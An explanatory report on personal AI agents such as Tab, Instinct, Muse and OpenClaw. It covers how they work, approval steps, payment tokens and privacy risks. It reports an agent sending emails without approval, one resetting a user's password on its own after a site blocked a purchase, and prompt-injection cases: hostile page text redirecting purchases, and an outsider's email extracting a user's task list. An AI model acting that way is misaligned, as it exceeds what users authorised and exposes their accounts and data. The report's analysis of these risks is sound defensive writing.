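# Tab, the personal AI assistant launched in October 2026 at a $300 million valuation

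## What a personal agent is and how it works by text message

Tab is an American startup whose AI assistant runs errands, such as ordering groceries, for people who text it on iMessage or WhatsApp. The company worked without publicity until 7 October 2026. Tom's Guide's *Meet Tab* gave Tab's valuation as $300 million and named two assistants already competing for the same users, Muse from Meta and Instinct from another startup. Tab was then still in private beta, open only to invited users.

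A personal agent is an AI system that does everyday tasks for one person, such as making purchases, bookings and phone calls, instead of only answering questions. Tab, Muse and Instinct are personal agents.

### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot takes a question and returns text. Someone whose phone bill is wrong can have it write a good letter of complaint, but still has to log in, find the bill, send the letter and watch for a reply. freeCodeCamp's *How to build and secure a personal AI agent with OpenClaw*, a tutorial for programmers, complains that "every interaction dead-ends at conversation." An agent with the right access can open the bill, send the letter and check the inbox for a reply three days later.

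Both run on a language model, the AI program that reads and writes text and, in an agent, decides the next step. On its own, a language model only continues a text and can't, for example, dial a phone number. Willison's *How coding agents work* gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which a model will almost certainly continue with "mat". A model becomes an agent when it is given tools, which are programs it can call to act, such as a web browser, a phone line or a calendar. The model writes a request for a tool, and the ordinary software around it, which engineers call a harness, carries out the request and returns the result to the model as more text.

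In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) describes collecting 211 definitions of "agent" from people on Twitter before settling on a short one: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM stands for large language model.) The definition includes a goal so that the loop has a stopping point. Willison dislikes the popular idea of agents as replacements for staff, because a program cannot take responsibility for its mistakes. This matters for software that spends money, because if the wrong groceries arrive, the user, the shop or the company behind the agent has to bear the loss.

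### The working loop

The loop is easiest to see in OpenClaw, a personal agent whose code and manuals are public. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* divides a run into six stages: intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming and persistence. A run might start when a user texts the agent to move a dentist's appointment to any afternoon next week.

The harness receives the text, identifies which conversation it belongs to and puts it in a queue. OpenClaw allows one run at a time in each conversation, so a second text sent a moment later cannot start another run that edits the same calendar while the first is still going. Next the harness adds standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes about the user and the conversation so far, so the new message is a small part of what the model reads.

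The model reads all of it and writes either a reply or a request for a tool. Here it would probably first request a calendar search, to find the appointment and the name of the practice. The harness checks that the request has the right form, runs the search and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reads the longer conversation and chooses another step, such as checking which afternoons are free, opening the practice's booking page or perhaps calling the reception desk. It may write a plan at the start, but any result can change that plan. If the booking page shows no free afternoons, for example, the model messages the user or calls the practice.

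Each pass feeds the growing record through the model again, which makes long errands expensive. AI companies bill by the token, which is a word fragment. Federico Viticci, editor of the Apple news site MacStories, used 180 million tokens while trying out OpenClaw (quoted in Gruber, 2026).

Feeding results back as text also creates the loop's best-known weakness, because the model can confuse text from a web page with the user's requests. Prompt injection is text placed in a web page, email or message that an agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, called prompt injection "still an industry-wide unsolved problem" when he announced the OpenClaw name in January 2026.

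One defence is an approval step, where the agent must get the user's explicit consent before it acts. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, describes a component that keeps high-risk tool calls pending until they are authorised. By default, OpenClaw gives each attempt at a task 48 hours, not counting time spent waiting for approval. The harness enforces the hold, so even if a model follows a hostile instruction and repeatedly requests a payment, the payment tool won't run until the user agrees. However, this protects only against actions the maker has listed as risky, and it depends on the user reading the question before typing yes. Muse has a similar step. Schenck (2026) reports in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* that Muse draws up its own plan and proceeds once the user authorises it.

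The run ends when the model writes a reply instead of another tool request. The harness sends the reply to the chat and saves the record. OpenClaw requires an answer to every direct request and sends the user an error notice if the model produces nothing after several tries. The final reply may be all that a user sees of the work by text message, so they may not discover that "done, Tuesday at three" was a mistake until Tuesday.

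### Where the memory is

The language model retains nothing about the user between runs. During an errand, the conversation record serves as short-term memory. To keep information for longer, the harness has to save notes and add them to the model's input later.

OpenClaw keeps these notes on the machine where it runs, in plain text files and a small database that the agent can search by meaning as well as by exact words. A nut allergy mentioned in March can therefore affect a grocery order in June. The agents examined in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) separate lasting lessons from daily notes. They also begin with questions about the agent's name, its style and how it should address its owner, a step the developers call hatching. People who don't want to run their own server usually use a hosted service, which stores the notes on the company's computers.

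*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) warns that an agent's memory can also keep errors, injected content and sensitive information after the conversation in which they arrived, and that these can affect what the agent does later, possibly for other users. Deleting a malicious email doesn't delete a note the agent has already taken from it.

### Acting as the user, or from accounts of its own

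An agent can work inside the user's own accounts. The cleaner way to give it access is OAuth, a common standard that lets a user authorize one service to act in their account at another without sharing the password. To connect a Gmail account, for example, the user signs in on Google's own page and approves a list of permissions. Google then issues the agent a digital key that covers those permissions, which the user can later cancel. Many websites don't offer this, so the agent needs a saved login, either a stored password or a browser session that is already signed in. With a saved login, the agent can usually do whatever the user can do on the site.

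This kind of access makes an agent useful very quickly. MacStories' *OpenClaw Showed Me What the Future of Personal AI Assistants Looks Like* describes how Viticci's agent could reach Gmail, the note-taking app Notion, a music account and the lights at home. Anyone who takes control of such an agent also gains access to the inbox.

Alternatively, the agent can use its own accounts and devices. It can ring the dentist from its own phone number, sign up to a shop with its own email address, and open websites and apps on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in a data centre, instead of on the user's devices. Mission Cloud's *Moltbot Clawdbot hands on building an AI assistant* describes how an early tester at a cloud consultancy gave an OpenClaw agent its own Apple ID and iMessage identity. Tab makes this separation its selling point and gives its assistant a phone number, computer and wallet.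 An agent set up this way has less of the user's information to leak, but it can't look up a booking reference in the user's inbox, and a receptionist may refuse to discuss a patient's appointment with it.

Many products combine access to the user's accounts with tools of their own. Pally's *What can an AI assistant do over text* says the assistant needs permission to use a person's accounts to summarize their inbox, change their calendar and send replies, but calls businesses itself and pays from the user's payment wallet up to a spending limit. Meta's *Introducing Muse* says Muse has a dedicated virtual machine with its own browser and works across the apps a person uses every day. Knowing that an assistant has its own computer therefore tells a buyer little about what it can access, since a separate machine signed in to someone's Gmail can still read that person's mail.

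### Decades of promises, and Facebook M

Technology companies have long promised assistants like these. In *Can Someone Finally Architect Personal Assistant AI?*, Siegler lists earlier attempts, from Apple's Knowledge Navigator, which was a concept video, to Microsoft's Bob, Clippy and Cortana. Siegler thinks they failed mainly because the technology wasn't good enough. It worked in a demonstration or two but broke almost everywhere else.

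Facebook tried to get round this by having people help its software. In 2015 it gave a small group of testers an assistant called M, which took requests by text in the Messenger app. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge*, M booked restaurants and plane tickets, argued with cable companies and once sent parrots to a rival news organisation. Its software drafted replies, and a contractor checked each one and rewrote it if it didn't make sense. The journalist Tom Simonite, quoted in Big Medium's *Facebook's perfect impossible chatbot*, instead described a human invisibly taking over whenever the algorithms could not work out a request. In both accounts, people did the hard part. Quartz's *Facebook contractors are helping train a computer to do their jobs* reported that they also recorded the steps they took, so that the software could learn to do without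 them.

M never learned enough to work without staff. Laurent Landowski, who led M, had told Simonite that full automation might be three or five years off, "but maybe it's 10 years or more". Messenger had 1.2 billion users by 2017, and an assistant that needs staff gets more expensive with each user it adds, so Facebook kept M to a few thousand. In April 2017 the general public got a feature that watched conversations and offered stickers, polls and similar suggestions. CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* (2018) describes M suggesting dinner plans to two friends who were discussing a novel with bloodless corpses in it. Facebook shut down the original M on 19 January 2018 and kept only the suggestions. Cost was probably the reason, although Facebook's statement talked about lessons learned and didn't mention money.

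### OpenClaw

The longer guess was about right. Language models improved, and programming was the first job that large numbers of people paid for an agent to do. Siegler sees Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, as the route to broader uses. In November 2025 Steinberger built WhatsApp Relay as a weekend project. Two months later, it had been renamed twice since Anthropic's lawyers objected to "Clawd", had drawn 2 million visitors in a single week, and had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code and bookmark projects they like.

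OpenClaw ran on the owner's computer and took instructions through WhatsApp, Telegram and other chat apps. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* reported that people had it send emails, summarise their inboxes, manage calendars and check in to flights. In the most widely shared story, an agent belonging to a developer, AJ Stuyvenberg, emailed car dealers over several days and got $4,200 off the price of a car. That is Stuyvenberg's own account, and nobody knows what discount the developer would have got without the agent. Still, M had needed a team of contractors for this sort of errand, while Stuyvenberg used free software and paid for tokens.

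The software was hard to set up. The owner had to install it, connect it to a language model and to each service, and keep a machine running. Viticci was delighted with it but still called it "a nerdy project, a tinkerer's laboratory". One of its maintainers warned that the project was far too dangerous for anyone who couldn't use a command line, which programmers use to control a computer by typing commands.

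That left a gap, which several companies were trying to fill by the summer of 2026. *Two new AI assistants have Silicon Valley buzzing* (Heath, 2026) reports that early users described Instinct as "OpenClaw for normal people". Heath judged that it ran on other companies' language models with some specialised training on top. If so, such a startup is mostly selling the set-up, hosting, tools and safeguards around the model. The set-up, at least, looks solvable. In *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse*, Bell (2026) found "very little learning curve" after a few days of testing. Siegler, writing just before Muse came out, was less sure about the errands themselves, and expected people to hand over small tasks long before they trusted an agent to book a holiday.

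### Why text messages

When M closed, Fox Business' *Facebook's "M" Was Always Doomed* said it had two fatal flaws, being entirely text-based and sitting inside a messaging service. The new startups advertise both as features. The criticism was reasonable in 2018, when the popular assistants all worked by voice.

The first argument for texting in 2026 is that it requires little of the user. A new customer of one small company gets a phone number, saves it as a contact and starts writing; Folk's *an ai assistant that lives in your imessage* promises no app to download, no browser tab and no login. The conversation appears among messages from family and friends, in a list people already check many times a day, whereas users have to be persuaded to install a new app and keep it.

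A message thread also suits the agent's loop because an errand can take two minutes or two days. The user can send a request, put the phone away, and answer the approval question when it arrives as a message. The agent can also write first, which is how Pally delivers reminders, alerts and a daily brief. However, Apple runs iMessage and Meta runs WhatsApp, so an agent can operate on them only as long as those companies' rules allow it.

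## Tab: the October 2026 launch and the assistant's own phone number, computer and wallet

Meta announced Muse, Tab's largest rival, on 8 September 2026. By the time Tab launched on 7 October, Tom's Guide was describing the race to build an everyday assistant as "getting crowded". Tab says people should trust its assistant over the others because it has its own phone number, computer and wallet.

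The company didn't disclose the assistant's price, its number of users, the language model behind it or how much money the company had raised at its $300 million valuation, so customers lack most of what they would need to compare it with a rival. The choice of model affects privacy as well as quality. If Tab rents a model from a larger AI company, as Heath judged Instinct to be doing, that company's servers process whatever Tab's users write. Models also differ in how easily a hostile web page can mislead them.

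A few months of private beta without a safety problem would also be weak evidence that Tab will be safe with a million users. Invited testers tend to be few and well disposed to the company, and attackers have little reason to target a service with so few accounts.

Saturday Startup Stories' *The world's first wearable AI* (2023) describes an earlier, unrelated product also called Tab, a disk worn as a necklace that turned its owner's speech into text for an AI to work with.

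### The privacy and security promises

Tab promises that it won't train AI on its users' data and that it keeps their bank details where the assistant can't read them. It also promises that the assistant must get explicit approval before a sensitive action and gets only the access a task needs. These are the company's own statements about a product that few outsiders have used.

The promise about training covers less than people might assume. Training on user data means using conversations to produce a later model, which might repeat parts of them to a stranger. A company that doesn't do this can still store every conversation for years, let staff read some of them to fix faults, or pass them to the supplier of its language model. An assistant that remembers an address and a nut allergy has to store them, so a careful customer would also want to know how long Tab keeps messages and who can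 open them.

The promise about bank details is probably the strongest, because ordinary software can enforce it whatever the language model does. If the card number sits in a separate store, and the payment tool fetches it only after the model requests a payment, the number never enters the model's input, so no trick on a web page can get the model to repeat it.

When an assistant shops through a web browser, though, its model takes in the text or an image of each page, so a checkout page with the card number typed in would still put that number into the model's input. Tab would have to mask the card fields, stop sending the page to the model while the software fills them in, or avoid using the card number.

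Payment is the action most likely to be on Tab's list of sensitive actions. It's less clear whether the assistant would stop before giving a home address to an unfamiliar shop, starting a free trial that turns into a subscription, or telling a caller when the house will be empty. Any of these could hurt a user more than overpaying for groceries.

Giving a program only the access it needs is an old rule in computer security, known as least privilege. It's easy to apply to payroll software, which does the same job every month, but harder to apply to an agent, whose plan changes as results come in. An order that starts on one grocer's website may end with a phone call to another, and either the language model or a set of fixed rules has to decide partway through whether the second grocer should get the address. Hostile text can influence the model's decision, while fixed rules will sometimes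 leave the assistant stuck and having to ask the user.

Joe Sullivan, Facebook's former chief security officer, said in The News International's *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (2026) that the access that makes these assistants productive can also endanger their users. The article was about Muse, Instinct and Rene, an assistant based on iMessage. Giving Tab a separate identity amounts to giving up some of that access and testing which errands it can still do.

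### A grocery order from text to delivery

Groceries suit this design because a shop will sell food to almost anyone with an address and a way to pay. A user could text the assistant on Tuesday asking for vegetables, oat milk, granola and something for Thursday's dinner for four, with no nuts, for under $80, delivered after six.

Tab has published only two steps of how it processes an order, the opening text and the request for approval. The rest of this account is inferred from how agents and online shops usually work, and it assumes that the wallet draws on the user's own card.

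| Step | What Tab can see | What the messaging company can see | What the shop can see | What the payment company can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user texts the request | The full text and the user's own number | Who is in contact with whom; on some business channels, the text as well | Nothing | Nothing |
| The assistant fills a basket | Every page the assistant opens | Nothing | The items, the delivery area and a visitor from a data centre | Nothing |
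| The user approves | The basket, the total and the answer | The same as for the request | Nothing | Nothing |
| The wallet pays | The shop, the items and the amount | Nothing | A card number or a substitute for it | The card, the shop, the amount and the time |
| The driver delivers | The address, and any call or text to the assistant's number | The same as for the request, if the assistant texts the user | The name, the address and the assistant's number | Nothing new, unless the shop adjusts the price |

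iMessage and WhatsApp encrypt personal messages end to end, so only the devices at each end can read them. In a conversation with Tab, one end is Tab's own system, which needs readable text because a language model can't act on encrypted text. Encryption therefore protects a user's messages from someone listening in on the network, and often from Apple or Meta, but not from Tab.

Whether Apple or Meta can read the text depends on how Tab connects to their apps. On Apple's official channel for businesses, Apple's servers briefly decrypt each message and pass it on over a separate encrypted link. If a business on WhatsApp has Meta host its side of the conversation, Meta's servers handle the readable text for the business. The user's settings also matter, because an iPhone that backs up to iCloud in the standard way stores a key to its messages in the backup, and Apple can open that backup.

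The grocer learns roughly where the user lives before any payment, because it needs a postcode to show stock and delivery times. It may not learn much about who the user is if the assistant opens an account with its own email address and phone number, because the account looks like a new customer's. But if the user already has an account, a grocer that compares delivery addresses can work out that both accounts belong to the same household. The user's loyalty points stay in the old account.

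Approval is more awkward for groceries than for a fixed-price item such as a book, because the total can change after the user approves it. Suppose the basket comes to $74 and the user replies yes. The grocer then weighs the vegetables and replaces out-of-stock granola with another brand. For this reason, grocers often reserve more than the estimate on the customer's card and charge the exact amount after packing. An approval for exactly $74 could make the order fail, so the approval has to allow for a higher total.

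The new granola may also contain nuts. The user approved the basket on Tuesday, but the grocer makes the swap on Thursday afternoon and sends a notice to the phone number on the order, which belongs to the assistant. The assistant then has to read the notice, connect it with the allergy, and either reject the swap or ask the user in time. If the user had placed the order personally, the notice would have gone directly to them, and they would be sure to care about it.

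Similarly, a delivery driver who can't find the door calls the assistant, which has to answer, understand the problem and text the user while the driver waits.

### How a payment token works

A payment token is a substitute for a card number that can be limited to one shop, amount or period. To set one up, the user types the real card number once, into a form run by a card network or payment company. That company stores the number securely and issues a different one in its place. At the checkout, the shop submits the token as if it were a card. The payment company checks that the right shop is using it, that the amount is within the limit and that the period hasn't ended. It then looks up the real card and asks the user's bank to approve the payment. The shop learns that the payment succeeded but never handles the real number.

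Many people already pay this way with Apple Pay without noticing. It stores a number specific to the phone instead of the card number and adds a one-time code to each payment, so a thief who copies the details of one purchase can't reuse them for another.

Tab could request a token for Thursday's dinner that works at one grocer, for up to $85, until Friday. If the assistant then opens a recipe page with hidden instructions to buy a gift card from another shop, and the model obeys, the payment company refuses the purchase because the token works only at the grocer.

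Now suppose the hostile text is in an outside seller's listing on the grocer's own site, and it gets the model to swap half the dinner for a $40 jar of honey. The shop, amount and date all match, so the payment goes through. The token hides the card number and caps the loss, but it doesn't record whether the user wanted the honey. Only the approval step can catch the swap, and only if the message to the user lists the items as well as the total.

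If the language model sets the spending limit, text that gets it to change an order can also get it to raise the limit. It's safer for ordinary software to take the shop and the amount from what the user approved and prevent the model from changing them afterwards.

### Whose money is in the wallet

Tokens would fit Tab's promise about bank details, and so would a Tab-issued card that users top up in advance. A purchase made with a token appears on the user's card statement, and the user can dispute it with the bank. With a topped-up card, the bank sees only a transfer to Tab, so a user who wants a refund for the honey has to ask Tab or the shop, but a thief can't take more than the balance. Users would also want to know what happens to that balance if the startup closes.

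In October, Bank of America told customers to stop sharing their banking passwords with AI agents (Collins, 2026, *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords*). By 20 November, several large US banks were telling customers to stop giving agents their financial details and warning that customers would be on their own if an agent got hacked or made a mistake (Collins, 2026, *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*).

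A wallet that never needs a bank password would satisfy the October advice. The November warning is harder for Tab to satisfy, because a customer who types a card number into any agent's wallet has arguably handed over financial details, even if the language model never receives them.

US law gives the banks some support. Under Regulation E, the federal rule on debit cards and electronic transfers, a bank must usually refund most of an unauthorised payment if the customer reports it promptly. But when a customer gives someone else a card or password, that person's payments generally count as authorised until the customer tells the bank otherwise. Regulators wrote this exception for people, such as a relative who borrows a card and overspends. It is debatable how it applies to a software agent, or to a criminal who has taken control of one. Until this is settled, a low spending limit is useful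 to the user whoever ends up paying.

### What the separate phone number protects

The best argument for giving the assistant its own number is that it keeps the user's verification codes out of the assistant's reach. Banks, email providers and many shops text a code to a customer's phone to confirm a login or reset a password. An agent that can read the user's texts can read those codes, and so can anyone who hijacks the agent, which may be enough to take over a bank account. An assistant with its own number receives codes only for accounts that it opened. A criminal who hijacked it could place orders through its grocery account, but couldn't use it to intercept a code from the user's bank.

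The separate number also keeps calls and texts about errands off the user's phone. If a grocer sells its customer list or hackers steal it, the marketing calls and fraudulent texts go to the assistant. When a user wants quotes from six plumbers, the assistant gets the follow-up calls from the five who weren't hired.

Tab still has the user's personal number, because the user texts the assistant from it, as well as the address, the order and the whole conversation. Outside companies learn less about the user, but Tab collects in one place information that would otherwise be spread across a phone, an inbox and several shop accounts. Whether this leaves the user better off depends on how well Tab protects its systems.

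Giving the assistant its own phone number also creates practical problems. Some services refuse to send verification codes to internet-based numbers, because fraudsters use them to open accounts in bulk. People often ignore calls from numbers they don't recognise. A user who leaves Tab may lose access to accounts tied to the assistant's number. Phone companies reassign old numbers, so a stranger could eventually receive the codes for those accounts, unless Tab first closes the accounts or moves them to the user's own number.

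A phone number for an agent isn't hard to obtain, either. Y Combinator's *AgentPhone* describes a two-person company, founded in 2026, that sells them to developers. The numbers work for calls, ordinary texts, iMessage and WhatsApp. Tab isn't among the customers it names, and may have a different arrangement. But a rival could copy this part of Tab's offer quickly. If a startup buys its numbers from a supplier, one more company handles its users' calls and codes. AgentPhone advertises its numbers as "a trusted identity", but a number alone is unlikely to make the dentist's receptionist trust an agent.

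### What the separate computer protects

When the assistant opens a malicious website on a virtual machine, any harmful software lands there and can't affect the user's laptop or reach its files and saved browser passwords. Muse also offers this benefit, using a virtual machine that runs in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

Knowing whether each user gets a separate computer would reveal more about Tab's safety than knowing that the assistant has one. If several users share a computer, a fault in the isolation between them could expose one household's orders to another.

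The other is whether Tab wipes the machine after each errand. If it does, an attack during one errand can't persist on the machine into the next, but the assistant has to sign in to every shop again, and shops tend to treat repeated logins from a fresh computer as suspicious. Keeping the machine as it was makes errands smoother, but it accumulates signed-in accounts, which make the machine more valuable to a thief.

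The company that runs a machine in a data centre also has access to it. Tab could record everything on the assistant's screen, and might have good reason to, since a recording would help settle a dispute over who placed an order. The recording would include anything else that appeared on the screen, including the user's address and past orders.

### If the user also connects an inbox

It matters a great deal whether Tab also asks users to connect an email account, a calendar or existing shop logins. It would have commercial reasons to ask, since its rivals already work inside people's accounts. An assistant can order dinner without access to the user's inbox, but it would probably need that access to return a jacket bought last month, because the order number is in an email.

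Connecting the user's inbox would undo much of what the separate number achieves. Many websites will send a password-reset link to an account's email address when anyone requests one, so a hijacked assistant that can read the user's mail could use those links to get into accounts unrelated to the errand. Accounts that also require a code from the user's phone would still be protected.

The user can also have the jacket returned without letting the assistant see the whole inbox, by forwarding the email with the order number or pasting the number into the chat. This takes half a minute each time, which is fine for an occasional return but tiresome for someone who wants an assistant to deal with thirty messages a day.

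Tab's promise to limit access would also be harder to keep for email than for some other accounts. Google lets a user share a calendar so that an outside service can see only which hours are busy, but Gmail's standard permissions cannot restrict a service to messages from one shop. If Tab's assistant had permission to read a user's Gmail, only Tab's own software would limit it to the jacket receipt, and the user could not check this from outside.

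## Instinct: an assistant with access to its users' email and messages

Instinct has access to its users' email and messages, and enough people have tried it to show the benefits and problems of that access. Noah Shinn, a former research scientist at the AI company Sierra, founded the startup, which investors valued at $10 billion in September 2026. The assistant was free then, and new users still needed an invitation.

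### What Instinct connects to

Users can give Instinct access to their email, messages, calendar, location, device audio and screens. *Official Instinct Breakdown (2026)* (Zeeb, 2026) found that its terms also cover cursor movements and keystrokes. Zeeb wrote for the blog of Vellum, which sells a competing assistant, but Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026) confirms most of this list. The policy also gives examples of other information users might provide, such as card details for booking rides and the usernames and passwords for their other accounts.

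Each connection is optional, but some are broad. Linking a Google account gives Instinct access to Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides and Tasks. Peter Yang made the link with a single tap when he compared four agents for Creator Economy's *Instinct vs Grok Bot vs ChatGPT vs Hermes*. Someone who only wants help with meetings may hand over years of letters and tax documents along with the calendar.

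Instinct also has its own virtual phone and computer, on which it opens web pages and apps and uses them as a person would, according to Dotson (2026) in *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation*. It has an email address too, so users can forward a message to it as they might to a colleague. Shinn explained the idea in an interview that appeared in Chinese in 虎嗅网's *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026). The assistant can also call its user, for example, Shinn said, to warn that a contract in the inbox needs a signature within five minutes.

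Instinct already had a separate phone and computer before Tab launched, and its users connect their private accounts anyway. If Tab is safer, it must be because of what its assistant can't access.

Instinct's "phone concierge" makes calls to handle restaurant reservations, doctors' appointments, cancellations and disputed bills. Dotson likens it to a "human-concierge" calling service that Meta is testing. The term suggests that people may make some of Instinct's calls, much as contractors did much of the work for Facebook's M. If so, those people may learn private details about users, such as their doctors' appointments.

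### How users' agents talk to each other

Two Instinct users can let their assistants communicate directly. Arranging a meeting usually takes several emails, but with access to both calendars, the assistants can find a free hour without involving either user. They can also exchange files such as PDFs and spreadsheets.

Instinct calls this a trust network. Users choose whom to connect with and how much each person's assistant may see. In Shinn's account, a married couple might share nearly everything, while a colleague's assistant would see only free hours and the emails about a joint project. If the colleague's assistant looked for anything else, the user's assistant would raise an alarm and block it. Shinn also described six friends whose assistants plan a weekly outing based on their calendars, shared interests and recent Spotify listening. The assistants once ordered a large Uber, planned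 the pick-up order and told each friend when to come downstairs.

"The emails about a joint project" is a much vaguer category than free hours. One message may have a paragraph about the project and another about a colleague's illness, and the software has to decide whether to share it.

### What people use it for

The fullest independent account is Bhatia's *I've been using an AI agent for a month* (2026), written for the phone news site Android Authority. Bhatia connected Instinct to WhatsApp and Gmail and gave it chores that would otherwise have gone undone. It watched flight prices, contacted airlines about missing loyalty points, dealt with customer support, collected insurance quotes and shortlisted hotels for a bachelor trip. It also built an interactive wedding invitation that no vendor had been able to make within Bhatia's budget. Wedding plans and work had left Bhatia behind on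 email, and each morning Instinct sent a list of the messages that needed attention.

Other users tell similar stories. Instinct searched Yang's email for ways to save money and found a Google subscription costing more than $1,000 a year. The investor Sheel Mohnot counted 677 messages in five days and 15 completed jobs, including lowering a Comcast bill. In *Instinct invite*, Neely (2026) called Instinct the first of many assistants to become part of daily life and liked its warnings about commute problems.

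These reports all come from people who chose to try a new assistant and then wrote about it publicly, so they probably make the product look better than it is. None includes a failure rate. Zeeb collected some failures from early testers, whose assistants got stuck on CAPTCHAs and two-factor login checks, and crashed repeatedly while trying to buy tickets for a popular event. Still, many of the successes depended on the connected accounts. An assistant without access to Yang's inbox could not have noticed the subscription.

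### Emails sent without approval

In August, Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, wrote in a public post that Instinct had "sent an innocuous email on my behalf without checking with me first". Stanton disconnected the assistant from email. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) quotes the post, which is the only evidence for the incident. But Stanton had otherwise come to trust the assistant more with each successful task, and so had little reason to invent it.

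Bhatia's experience makes Stanton's complaint more believable. Bhatia was using Instinct to draft a reply to a company's PR representative, and Instinct sent it before Bhatia had decided what to say. This caused no harm. Bhatia had signed up in September, so Instinct was still sending unapproved email after Stanton complained.

It isn't known why either email went out. Drafting by chat makes such a mistake easy, because the user's edits and consent arrive in the same stream of messages. "That's better, but mention Friday" might mean that the email can be sent once Friday is added, or that the user wants to see it again first. If the language model has to interpret the message, it will sometimes be wrong. A stricter approval step would hold the email until the user approved that exact version.

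Shinn says Instinct has something close to this, with two checks that run separately from the main model. One screens incoming material for hostile instructions, while the other inspects what the assistant is about to do and can block it or ask the user to confirm. If the second check was running during Bhatia's month, either it failed or Instinct hadn't set it to stop an ordinary email. The latter seems more likely to me, since an assistant that asks before every email soon becomes a nuisance.

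Bhatia has since told Instinct to always ask for permission. This may well help, but if Instinct stores the request only as a note for the language model to read, the model can still overlook it.

### Copies that remain after disconnecting

At 11 a.m. on 21 August, Claire Vo, who founded an AI product company, disconnected Instinct from Google. At 2 p.m. the assistant sent a summary of Vo's inbox.

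Instinct had probably kept copies of the emails to search later, which is the explanation given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* (2026). Instinct appeared to be still reading the account, but the newest stored email dated from before the disconnection, and Vo found the full text of messages in a data export. This is the best supported of the complaints, because Vo had the export as well as the summary.

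Disconnecting an account stops the assistant from fetching new mail but does not delete the copies already in the company's database. Instinct stated this in its policy, in a sentence Yang quotes, but many people would expect "disconnect" to mean that the assistant no longer has their email.

Vo couldn't delete the copies at first. Yang had the same trouble with stored Gmail records, and Instinct's team then added a setting for deleting external data, according to Captain Compliance, a privacy compliance company. The response was quick and useful, but it left deletion as a second step. In October, Bhatia was still warning readers, based on other users' reports, that they had to request deletion themselves. It's unclear whether Instinct has since combined the two steps, or whether the setting also removes the assistant's notes on the emails.

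Some of the loudest warnings about Vo's case came from competitors. Norton's *Is Instinct safe to use?*, for example, moves from the privacy risk to Norton's own family assistant within two paragraphs. That's a reason to go back to Vo and Yang's findings, which were serious even without exaggeration.

Another complaint was about a document that seemed to belong to a stranger. If the document was real, Instinct had let one customer's data reach another, which would be worse than anything Vo found. But language models can invent a convincing letter or invoice, including the name and address of a person who doesn't exist. Unless the supposed owner is found, the complaint is weak evidence of a leak.

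### What the terms let Instinct do

In its terms of service, Instinct claimed a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence over users' material, including for training AI models, and could pass that licence on to other companies. This went much further than the permission to copy email that any service needs in order to store it. Captain Compliance points out that such a licence is hard to reconcile with US state laws that give people a right to have their data deleted.

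Under its privacy policy, revised on 26 August, Instinct trains on users' information by default, but users can opt out in the settings. Opting out is not retroactive, so models already trained on a user's messages stay in use. Instinct may still train on material flagged for a safety review after a user opts out.

Instinct promises not to train at all on data it receives directly from Google Workspace or use it for advertising, and it bars outside model suppliers from training on it. Zeeb found no matching promise for Microsoft accounts, messaging apps, screen captures, audio or location.

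The word "directly" may matter a good deal. The policy clearly covers an email that arrives through Google's official connection. But the same email might also reach Instinct in a screen capture, in a message the user forwarded, or when the assistant signs in to Gmail through a web browser with the user's password. The policy's wording leaves room to argue that it doesn't cover those copies.

Zeeb also found that the terms appoint Instinct as the user's agent, with authority to make binding agreements, and hold the user responsible for the consequences. Users give up the right to join a class action and must take disputes to arbitration, a private process outside the courts. Under these terms, if the assistant accepts a plumber's quote that the user never saw, the user may owe the plumber. Zeeb may have read a version of the policy from before its August revision.

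The company told the Wall Street Journal that it was taking the concerns seriously. Shinn has ruled out advertising, arguing that an assistant smarter than its user and paid by advertisers would be dangerously good at persuasion. Instinct plans instead to take a commission from businesses on what its users buy. Ruling out advertising removes one reason to mine people's email, but a founder's statement in an interview doesn't bind the company as its terms would.

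### Why the useful access is also the dangerous access

Instinct can cancel subscriptions its users have forgotten. Shinn says the assistant opens the website, signs in, takes the verification code from the user's inbox, turns off the renewal, and then tells the user only how much money it has saved.

Yang's cancellation went less smoothly. Instinct asked Yang for a two-factor code, and when that didn't work, it asked for the Google password to store in a part of the service called the vault. It then cancelled the subscription. Yang was pleased with the result but uneasy about not being able to see what Instinct did with the password. Yang would now trust it with errands such as buying cinema tickets, but not much beyond that.

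The investor Anish Acharya reported that when a site blocked a purchase, Instinct reset the password on its own and carried on. An assistant without access to the inbox would have had to stop and ask. The reset is convenient for a customer in a hurry, but a thief could use the same method, and the shop can't easily tell a thief's reset from the assistant's.

An assistant can also do damage without a thief being involved. Misreading a request wastes a few minutes if the assistant is only searching for flights, but an assistant with access to email and a bank card can send a half-written letter to a client or cancel an insurance policy that looked unused. Mistakes may be no more likely with this access, but they do more harm before anyone notices.

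Hostile emails add to the danger. Alex Cohen, co-founder of the health technology company Hello Patient, used a new address to email an inbox that Instinct was monitoring and ask for a summary of all open tasks. Instinct provided one. The same request did not work when Yang tried it later, so the company appears to have fixed that vulnerability.

Cautious users can connect a spare email account with nothing important in it. This limits the harm, but it also removes most of what impressed people, because a spare account has no forgotten subscriptions or unanswered emails from an airline.

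Shinn says that ordinary users take two or three weeks to connect a bank card, an inbox or a full calendar to Instinct, and that about 80% of those who connect at least one of these and find the assistant valuable stay for the long term. Part of that must be selection, since people who already like the assistant are the ones who trust it with a card. Even so, the pattern gives Instinct a commercial reason to want users to connect their accounts early.

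### The people whose messages it reads

Bhatia agreed to let Instinct read Gmail. The PR representative didn't, and nor did anyone else who had written to Bhatia.

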